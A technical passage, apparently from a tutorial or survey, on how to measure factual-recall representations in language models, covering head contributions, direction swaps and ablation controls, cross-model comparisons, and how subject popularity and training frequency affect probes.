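So far, an attribute has counted as used if it changes the answer to a question about that attribute. But attributes also affect the scores of words that don't answer the prompt. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) traced how Pythia 2.8B completes 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". To measure how much each attention head and MLP directly adds to every word's score, they multiplied its output at the final position by the output matrix. For attention heads, they also separated the contribution of the subject's tokens from that of the relation's tokens.

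The answer's score turned out to be a sum of several contributions. Subject heads read mainly from the subject and add its attributes, such as "France" and "Paris". Relation heads read mainly from the relation and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the final position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type. "France" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score. Excluding several components that lowered scores, the subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's score, the relation heads 24 percent, the mixed heads 27 percent and the MLPs 30 percent.

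The subject heads often add attributes that do not fit the question. One head raises the score of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asks which country he is from. The traces are visible in the final ranking:

| Prompt | Top word | Other attributes of the subject, with rank |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the country of | France | Paris (3), Europe (13) |
| Tom Brady plays the sport of | football | quarterback (5), NFL (24) |
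| Michael Jordan plays in the league called the | NBA | United States (7), USA (24) |
| Alan Turing is a professor at the university of | Manchester | computer science (14), Bletchley Park (30) |

If removing the sport direction lowers the score of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of", that direction affects the model's output. But the answer here is a country, and it may not depend on the sport at all. Anyone claiming that the model uses an attribute should therefore specify the question and whether the top answer changed or only a score.

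Removing an attribute can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model used that attribute. Suppose the relation adds 3.5 points to "football" and 3 to every other sport, and the subject adds another 2 to the player's own sport. For a basketball player, the scores are 5 for "basketball" and 3.5 for "football", so removing the subject's contribution changes the answer to "football". For a football player, the same removal lowers the score for "football" from 5.5 to 3.5, but the answer is still "football". The test should therefore use subjects whose answers are not the model's default and record the correct answer's lead over the alternatives.

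Chughtai and colleagues also measured how much each group mattered by cutting its direct path to the output. Cutting this path for the subject heads raised the model's loss by 250 percent for the countries of landmarks but only 17 percent for athletes' sports, where the mixed heads mattered more. They cut only the direct path because backup components can compensate when a head is removed entirely. Such backups could also hide the effect of removing an attribute from the subject's vector.

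Most of this evidence comes from one small model, and the boundaries between the types of head are partly arbitrary. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, relation heads often favored the correct answer. This stopped when Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, so in that model some information about the subject reaches these heads through the relation's tokens.

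### Swapping two words in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens provides a direction for every word in the vocabulary, so it allows a swap without a second subject or any labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the operation. To exchange "hockey" and "basketball", one splits the vector into a part along each word's lens direction and a remainder r at right angles to both, then trades the two amounts:

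before: h = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + r

after: h_new = c₂u₁ + c₁u₂ + r

If Messier's vector has 5 units of "hockey" and 1 of "basketball", it ends up with 1 unit of "hockey" and 5 of "basketball". The rest stays in r, including everything the lens would attribute to other causes and any information about his hockey career that lies outside these two directions.

This makes a successful swap strong evidence that the model responds to the lens-readable part of the attribute. A failed swap is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the attribute, because it may use a part the lens can't read. In the paper's experiments on Claude, most of the model's features lay outside the part the lens can read. When the readable part was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Recalling an athlete's sport may be one of the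 inferences that survive. The experiments mainly tested concepts that Claude keeps active during a task, so their success rates would not apply directly to attributes represented at the end of a person's name.

### Damage to correlated information

Whichever method is used to choose a direction, removing it can also remove information about other attributes. Nationality correlates with native language, birthplace and the style of a person's name, so a direction that predicts nationality will usually carry some information about these as well. If the model can no longer identify someone as French after the removal, the cause may be the loss of this other information rather than the loss of nationality itself.

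Removing a random direction is a common control, but it is often too mild. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the variance. If the nationality direction carries 1 percent, removing it takes out about 41 times as much. A better control is to remove a direction that carries as much variance as nationality but encodes something else, such as gender. One should also ask the model about the person's other attributes after the removal, as RAVEL does after a swap. If every answer gets worse by the same amount, the removal has caused general damage.

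### Swaps that open an unused path

A swap can also change the answer through a pathway that the model never uses on normal text, the kind Grant and colleagues warned about. This can happen even if the swap changes only a single direction.

Suppose a vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for French people and −1 for Italians, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but if it were positive, the model would answer "France". Replacing the component of an Italian's vector, (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1)/√2 with that of a French person's vector, (1, 0), gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the model answers "France", although it never uses either number to recall nationality.

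Testing on new people would not reveal the problem, because the swap works for every Italian. DAS is especially prone to this problem, since it is trained to find any direction that produces the desired answer.

Replacing the whole vector reveals the artificial path. The Italian's vector becomes (1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the answer does not change. If swapping a few directions changes the answer but replacing the whole vector at the same layer does not, the swap probably acts through an artificial path. In GPT-J, the edits by Hernandez and colleagues and the replacement of the whole vector succeeded and failed at similar layers, which makes such a path a less likely explanation for their results.

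## Comparing models and subjects of different popularity

Each measurement so far has come from one model and one list of subjects. Researchers often also compare how well different models represent people, or how well one model represents famous and obscure people. Both comparisons are easy to get wrong, because models can differ in how they split names into tokens and scale their vectors, and famous people differ from obscure ones in other ways besides fame.

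### What to match between two models

GPT-2 XL has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Qwen2.5 1.5B has one of 151,936, so an answer ranked 100th is in the top 0.20 percent for GPT-2 XL and the top 0.07 percent for Qwen2.5. A fairer comparison ranks the answer among a fixed list of candidates, such as the same 30 countries, after dropping any that share a first token in either model. The models may also split the same name into different numbers of tokens. GPT-2 splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon", while a larger vocabulary may contain the whole name. Comparing only names with the same number of tokens in both models removes this difference, although it favors common names.

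Expressing layers as fractions of depth helps, but two models can be at different stages of processing at the same fraction. When Hochman and colleagues locked the subject's vectors, these sufficed for the answer after about 18 percent of the layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 25 percent in Qwen3 8B. At 20 percent depth, the average subject would be past this point in Llama but not in Qwen. Comparing whole curves, or each model's best layer on validation subjects, is safer.

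The vectors also need a common scale. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, rescale every number in the vector separately, using its range over a set of subjects:

scaled value = (value − smallest value) / (largest value − smallest value)

The results run from 0 to 1 in every model, but one extreme subject can push the others into a narrow range. If 999 subjects have values between 0 and 1 and one has a value of 100, the 999 end up between 0 and 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation is less sensitive to such outliers. Neither method corrects for the width of the vectors. A probe on a 4,096-dimensional Llama 3.1 8B vector has more free parameters than one on a 1,600-dimensional GPT-2 XL vector, so the comparison is worth repeating with both reduced to the same number of principal components.

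Finally, a comparison of two models should use facts that both get right. Suppose a probe reads occupations correctly for 90 percent of popular people and 60 percent of rare ones, in both models. Model A gives the correct occupation for 400 popular and 100 rare people. Model B does so for the same 500 people and another 300 rare ones. If each model is tested on everyone whose occupation it gives correctly, the probe scores 84 percent on A and 75 percent on B, even though B gets more occupations right. On the 500 people they share, the probe scores 84 percent for both models. The other 300 should be scored separately, because B's correct answers about them are the reason to prefer it.

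### Attention and MLPs in 17 models

Models can also differ in which sublayers build the subject representation. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, from September 2025, examined this in 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly predicted CounterFact facts. It ran three tests at the last-subject position, the first two adapted from Meng and colleagues and the third from Geva and colleagues:

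1. **Restoring:** restore the output of one attention or MLP sublayer in a run with a noisy name.
2. **Severing:** restore the vector after a layer, but keep one sublayer's output at its noisy value.
3. **Zeroing:** set the attention or MLP updates to zero in five consecutive layers, and count how many of the model's top 50 tokens still relate to the subject.

In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLP outputs brought back the most probability. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention outputs had a strong effect, which a concentration score placed mainly in the fourth layer. The score is the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

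G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2L Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the effect of layer i and L is the number of layers. With four layers, G is 0 if they all contribute equally and 0.75 if one contributes everything.

Zeroing gave similar results. Blocking early attention caused a large loss in Qwen but not in GPT-2 XL or Llama 3.2 1B. Severing did not produce a similar pattern. The table shows the percentage of the recovered probability that disappeared when the researchers severed the layer with the most concentrated effect.

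| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

By this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention matters less in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. The paper attributes this to information getting around a severed attention layer by other routes, and treats zeroing as the more reliable test. This explanation is plausible, but the 83.6 percent figure still shows that Qwen needs its early MLPs. It is safer to conclude only that early attention does more in Qwen than in the GPT-2 models, not that it has replaced the MLPs.

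Restoring attention could also exaggerate its role. The noise affects every token of the name, and restoring the clean attention output at "Duncan" brings back clean information about "Tim". Later MLPs could then look up the sport as usual, and the fact would seem to come from attention, which had only helped identify the name. The single-token version of the experiment helps test this, because a one-token name has no earlier tokens to gather. Early attention still had a stronger effect in Qwen than in the GPT models, so assembling the name doesn't fully explain the result.

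The difference depends more on a model's base model than on its name. The DeepSeek models in the comparison are Qwen models and one Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its own larger model, R1. In the restoring test, each behaved like the family it was based on. However, restoring early attention also had a clear effect in GPT-2 Large, and zeroing early attention caused a clear drop in Llama 3.2 3B, although the restoring test had indicated that its MLPs mattered. One Qwen-based DeepSeek model gave inconsistent results.

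None of the design features in the comparison explains the pattern. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B have MLPs of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 units), yet Llama relies on early MLPs and Qwen on early attention. Both use the same memory-saving form of attention, and neither the number of heads nor vocabulary size separates the families. The difference could come from the training data, which the experiments did not vary.

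The last-subject position and the early layers are important in the other model families, as they are in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the role of early MLPs needs to be tested separately in each model. The zeroing results for Qwen are not comparable with the 88 percent fall that Geva and colleagues measured in GPT-2, because the newer test uses loose rather than exact matching. It counts a token as related if a separate language model gives it a similarity of at least 0.7 to any word in the bank, so "painting" matches "art". With hundreds of words in a bank, this must produce more chance matches than exact matching does.

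### Model size

Larger models are usually also trained on more text, so the effect of size is hard to isolate. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) avoided this problem by training models with 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion parameters on the same text, English Wikipedia. The models were then tested on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity. Larger models did better on facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 100 passages of the training text, but size made little difference for facts with fewer such passages.

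The test measured answers, not vectors, and all three models are small. Still, it suggests that a difference between a small and a large model may appear only among popular subjects, so a test set full of obscure people could miss it.

The same questions show how much the choice of subjects affects a score. The table compares the percentage of correct answers on all of PopQA with the percentage on facts whose subject and answer often appear together.

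| Model | All questions | Frequent facts |
|---|---|---|
| LMEnt | 7.4 | 66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 8.7 | 67 |
| OLMo 1B | 10.4 | 66 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 13.9 | 74 |
| SmolLM 1.7B | 14.9 | 73 |

On frequent facts, the LMEnt model matches Pythia and OLMo 1B with less than 5 percent as much training text. The largest gap between models in the table is 8 points, while each model scores more than 55 points lower on all questions than on frequent facts.

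### Measuring popularity

The most direct measure of popularity is the number of training documents that mention the subject. Counting them requires access to the training text, which few developers publish, and a way to recognize mentions. Searching for the subject's name is unreliable because "Buffalo", for example, can mean a city, an animal or the American football team the Buffalo Bills, and many passages about the team call it only "the Bills" or "the team".

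Gottesman and colleagues labeled mentions of entities using Wikipedia's hyperlinks, a program that matches names to Wikidata entries from their context, and another that identifies which entity a phrase such as "the team" refers to. They obtained about 400 million labeled mentions of more than 7 million entities. In a test on 1,000 entities, another language model judged at least 97 percent of the passages retrieved with these labels to be about the right entity. Precision for an exact-name search fell to 84 percent as it returned more passages. Adding nicknames and ignoring capitalization lowered precision to 27 percent, so including more aliases can make a count less accurate.

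String errors affect some subjects more than others. An obscure actor who shares a name with a well-known rabbi would be counted as appearing in the rabbi's documents and look popular, while a team that most writers call by a nickname would look rarer than it is.

Page views are easy to get for any subject with a Wikipedia article, but they measure what people look up, not what was in the model's training data. A death or a film release can bring millions of views without adding much text to that data. Views are also extremely uneven across subjects, so a correlation with raw views depends mostly on a few celebrities. For biographies written by the chat model Vicuna 13B, the share of correct claims had a correlation of 0.37 with raw page views, which rose to 0.65 when Gottesman and Geva took the logarithm and set a threshold. A weak correlation with raw page views is therefore poor evidence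 that popularity doesn't matter.

A third option is the number of statements in the subject's Wikidata entry. It is free and doesn't fluctuate with the news, but it depends on who edited the entry. Automated imports give many obscure stars long lists of coordinates and brightness values, while a popular singer's entry may have gaps. Statement counts are therefore more useful for ranking subjects of one type, such as athletes, than for comparing athletes with stars.

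All of these measures describe the subject of a fact but not its answer. For the 1-billion-parameter LMEnt model, the number of passages that mention both subject and answer tracked accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than the page views of either. The pattern also held for models trained on more than Wikipedia, so co-occurrence counts from Wikipedia are a reasonable substitute when a model's training text is secret.

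### Frequency during training

How often a fact appears in training does not alone determine whether a model knows it. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model every 20,000 training steps to see which facts it had learned or forgotten. It learned some facts that had appeared only 1 to 10 times in an interval and forgot some that had appeared more than 1,000 times. The model learned the most in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest. Answers about countries also improved most in that interval, but answers about religion improved most in the one before.

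How the training text refers to the subject and the answer may explain part of this. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the model was more likely to answer correctly when a larger share of training steps named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a description. This is only a correlation, but retraining the model with the pronouns replaced by names would show whether explicit names cause better learning.

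Popularity also affects tests that put a falsehood in the prompt, like the one in which GPT-J repeats that Oslo is the capital of England. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and counted how often it repeated the false answer. Early in training, it did so in 58 to 78 percent of cases. Later, the more often the subject and the true answer appeared together in its training text, the less often it repeated the false one. Researchers testing a lens that recovers true answers from such prompts should therefore report results by frequency, because a difference between relations could otherwise come from how common their facts are.

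These experiments measure only the model's answers, but the suite could also be used to measure vectors. It records which training step introduced each passage and includes a saved model for every 1,000 steps. A researcher could pick a person who first appears at step 40,500, train an occupation probe on each of the models saved at steps 40,000 and 41,000, and check whether the reading for that person changes more than the readings for others.

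### Frequency and linear maps

Rohweder and colleagues note from earlier work that linear maps are more faithful for relations whose subjects and answers often occur together in the training text. That work also measured this relationship by the success of edits made through the inverse of a fitted map. In GPT-J, average success exceeded 90 percent once subjects and answers occurred together about 1,100 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for OLMo 7B and 4,400 for OLMo 1B.

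These thresholds describe averages, and some relations have good linear maps at lower counts. The link between frequency and linearity appeared at every phase of training, so it is not only a result of finished models being more capable. The smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many co-occurrences as the larger one, which suggests that size helps, but the two models came from different releases and may also differ in other ways.

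The thresholds also don't show that frequency produces linearity directly. Linear maps did better on relations that the model answered more accurately, and accuracy rises with frequency too. A frequent fact might have a good linear map only because the model gets it right. Comparing frequent and rare facts on which the model is equally accurate would help separate the effect of frequency from that of accuracy.

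Rohweder and colleagues counted documents in the published training text of OLMo 3 7B and correlated several frequencies with faithfulness across 28 relations. Here c_s is the number of documents that contain the subject, c_o is the number that contain the answer, and c_so is the number that contain both.

| Measure | Rank correlation with faithfulness | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subject frequency, c_s | 0.14 | 0.484 |
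| Answer frequency, c_o | 0.57 | 0.001 |
| Both together, c_so | 0.46 | 0.015 |
| Average of log(1 + c_so) | 0.42 | 0.026 |
| Share of subject's documents with the answer, c_so / c_s | 0.45 | 0.017 |
| Same share, from summed counts | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| Share of answer's documents with the subject, c_so / c_o | −0.41 | 0.028 |
| Same share, from summed counts | −0.15 | 0.461 |
| First share minus second | 0.48 | 0.009 |

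Subject frequency hardly predicts faithfulness, while answer frequency predicts it fairly well. With only 28 relations, the difference between 0.57 for answers and 0.46 for co-occurrence is too small to interpret. The p-values are also not corrected for the number of measures tried. If each is multiplied by nine, a strict correction, only the results for answer frequency and summed counts (0.55) remain significant at the 0.05 level. The entity lens predicts faithfulness better than any of these measures in this model.

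The two shares have opposite signs because they are high for different kinds of relation. Suppose an athlete appears in 1,000 documents, 600 of which contain "basketball", and the word appears in a million documents. The first share is 600/1,000, or 0.6, and the second is 600/1,000,000, or 0.0006. For a person's father, the second share may be close to 1, because most documents that name the father are about the child. Linear maps work well for sports and almost never for fathers, so a high second share goes with low faithfulness.

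Answer frequency may therefore stand in for the type of answer. Continents and languages are common words that many subjects share, while fathers and chief executives are individual people. In a separate test, also on OLMo, faithfulness had a correlation of −0.11 with the model's probability of producing the answer's first token after a generic phrase. The two results are compatible, because a father called John has a very common first token but a rare full name. Faithfulness seems to depend on how well known the whole answer is, or how many subjects share it, rather than on how readily the model produces its first token.

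The counts are rough because Rohweder and colleagues matched literal names without aliases and counted a document as a co-occurrence even if the two names were thousands of words apart.

### Why relations and subjects can give different results

A subject's popularity may still matter within a single relation, despite the correlation of 0.14. OLMo's map for capitals got 7 of 9 benchmark countries right but only 5 of 13 rarer ones, and the map for largest cities had the same scores. The model itself answered correctly in every case, so missing knowledge cannot explain the gap. Chance might explain it, since a difference at least this extreme would occur about one time in ten if the two groups were equally easy. The largest-city result adds little evidence because it uses the same countries.

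Comparing relations can give different results from comparing subjects within a relation. Subject frequency is nearly identical for capitals and currencies, so it cannot explain why the map for one relation is far more faithful than the map for the other, even if every rare country does worse than every popular one within each relation. The attributes rate has the same limitation.

The two levels can even point in opposite directions. The figures in this example are invented.

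| Relation | Share of subjects that are popular | Faithfulness, popular | Faithfulness, rare | Faithfulness, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of landmark | 10% | 98% | 90% | 91% |
| Chief executive of company | 80% | 10% | 2% | 8% |

Within each relation, faithfulness is 8 points higher for popular subjects than for rare ones. But the relation with more popular subjects has much lower faithfulness overall, so comparing the two relations' averages would make popularity appear to reduce faithfulness.

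To measure the effect of the subject's popularity, one has to compare subjects within a relation. With enough facts, a logistic regression can do this for all relations together:

log odds of success = a_r + b₁ log(1 + c_s) + b₂ log(1 + c_o) + b₃ log(1 + c_so)

Each relation r has its own constant a_r, which accounts for some relations being harder than others, as chief executives are harder than continents. The other coefficients then describe differences between facts within the same relation. The three counts are correlated, so the intervals for the individual coefficients will be wide unless the data include popular subjects that rarely appear with their answer. The intervals should again come from resampling whole subjects.

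### Estimating knowledge from the subject's vector

Researchers often use a subject's popularity to estimate how much a model knows about it, but the subject's vector may provide a more direct estimate. Gottesman and Geva trained a probe called KEEN to predict, from this vector, the share of questions about the subject that the model will answer correctly. They generated an average of 5.3 questions for each of 3,472 subjects from PopQA. For example, Pythia 12B answered 67 percent of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the probe's target for his vector was 0.67.

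They put each name into the prompt "This document describes", took the vector at its last token from three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way through the network, rescaled the vectors and averaged them into z. The probe is

predicted accuracy = σ(θ · z)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The training and test sets had no subjects in common. The table gives correlations between predicted and actual accuracy for the test subjects.

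| Model | Page views | Last MLP output | Last attention output | KEEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Pythia 6B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

For Llama 2 7B, the KEEN probe accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in accuracy between subjects, and page views account for about 7 percent. The page-view column uses raw views, which understates how well popularity predicts accuracy, but KEEN also did better than the logarithm of page views on these questions. KEEN's lead over the attention and MLP outputs is less informative because those come from the last layer, so part of the gap may be due to the choice of layer.

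The probe may also have learned which types of subject have easy questions. Gottesman and Geva trained a version of the probe on the vector's token scores and looked at the tokens with the largest weights. Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the prediction, and word fragments and numbers lowered it. Vicuna correctly answered every question about the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team, compared with an average of 45 percent. The questions about a sports team probably include which sport it plays, which is easier than naming a screenwriter. None of the baselines in the table uses the subject's type and the relations asked about. Adding a baseline that does would show how much the probe detects about individual subjects.

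Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the probe detects knowledge. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on questions about that subject rose by 0.16 on average, and the original probe's score rose by 0.18.

The extra training also made the model worse at questions about other subjects, but those subjects' scores hardly changed. For 85 of them, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49. Gottesman and Geva then took the subject's vectors from a middle layer and inserted them into the second-to-last layer, which skips most of the later processing. Accuracy returned to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The vectors still held the information, but the later layers had stopped using it. A drop in a model's accuracy after further training is therefore weak evidence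 that its subject representations have changed.

KEEN gives one score per subject, so a score of 0.55 for Napoleon doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy he attended. Its predictions also tend to be too high for little-known subjects and too low for well-known ones. The lower correlations for the larger Pythia and Llama models do not show that their vectors contain less knowledge, because a correlation also depends on how much accuracy varies between subjects, which can differ from model to model.

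### Separating popularity from its companions

Popular subjects tend to have other advantages, and each of them needs its own control.

Famous athletes may be more likely to play popular sports, which a model also predicts more often. Comparing famous and obscure athletes within one sport keeps the correct answer the same for both groups. However, a model that outputs "football" by default would still score well on both groups of football players, so the comparison should cover several sports and include the constant-answer baseline.

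**Name ambiguity.** A model is more likely to confuse an obscure person with a famous namesake than the other way round. Asking it to describe each subject reveals many of these cases. They should be labeled and kept, because removing them hides one way that low popularity causes errors. Rare names may also split into more tokens, so names should have similar token counts across popularity groups.

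**Knowledge of the fact.** A low probe score for obscure people may mean only that the model doesn't know them. Scoring known and unknown facts separately within each level of popularity helps, but for obscure people, more of the facts counted as known are lucky guesses or inferences from the person's name.

The measurement itself can create differences between famous and obscure subjects. Famous subjects have larger attribute banks, which raises their attributes rate by chance. A probe trained mostly on famous people may also work less well on obscure ones. Training a second probe only on obscure people tests this. If the second probe reads their attributes well and the first doesn't, the vectors contain the attribute in a form that the first probe didn't learn.

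### A stratified design

The controls fit together in a design that divides subjects into groups before measuring anything. For the sports of athletes, it could look like this:

1. Count the documents that mention both the athlete and the sport, and form four bands: 1–10, 11–100, 101–1,000 and more than 1,000. If the training text is not public, use Wikipedia counts or the logarithm of page views.
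2. For each of five sports, draw 80 athletes per band with similar name lengths, which gives 1,600 in total.
3. Have every model describe each athlete and name the sport in several wordings. Record confusions, unstable answers and likely guesses.
4. Put half of each group in the training set, so that every band has equal weight, and keep the other half for testing.
5. Score each band separately for known and unknown facts, next to a name-only classifier.
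6. Use the same athletes for every model, and compare models band by band.

Each band then has 200 test athletes. At an accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error of the difference between two bands is 4 points. The true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11 points, for an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a 5-point gap equally often would take about 1,000 test athletes per band.

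The invented results below are for one model. A fact counts as known if the model names the right sport once.

| Documents with athlete and sport | Known | Probe, known | Probe, unknown | Probe, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 100% | 95% | none | 95% |
| 101–1,000 | 84% | 93% | 51% | 86% |
| 11–100 | 52% | 85% | 51% | 69% |
| 1–10 | 30% | 70% | 51% | 57% |

The last column falls by 38 points from the top band to the bottom one, and the column for known facts falls by 25. Correct guesses could explain the drop for known facts, so it doesn't establish that the model represents obscure athletes less clearly even when it knows their sport. If the model guesses at random among five sports when it doesn't know, one guess in five is right. In the bottom band, the 30 percent of facts counted as known would then consist of 12.5 percent that the model really knows and 17.5 percent that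 it guesses correctly. If the probe scores 95 percent on the first group and 51 percent on the second, the average is about 69 percent, almost exactly the figure in the table. The same calculation reproduces the other two bands. In this example, popularity affects how many athletes' sports the model knows but not how well the probe reads the ones it knows. Only a stricter test of knowledge, such as requiring the same answer across several wordings, would reveal this.
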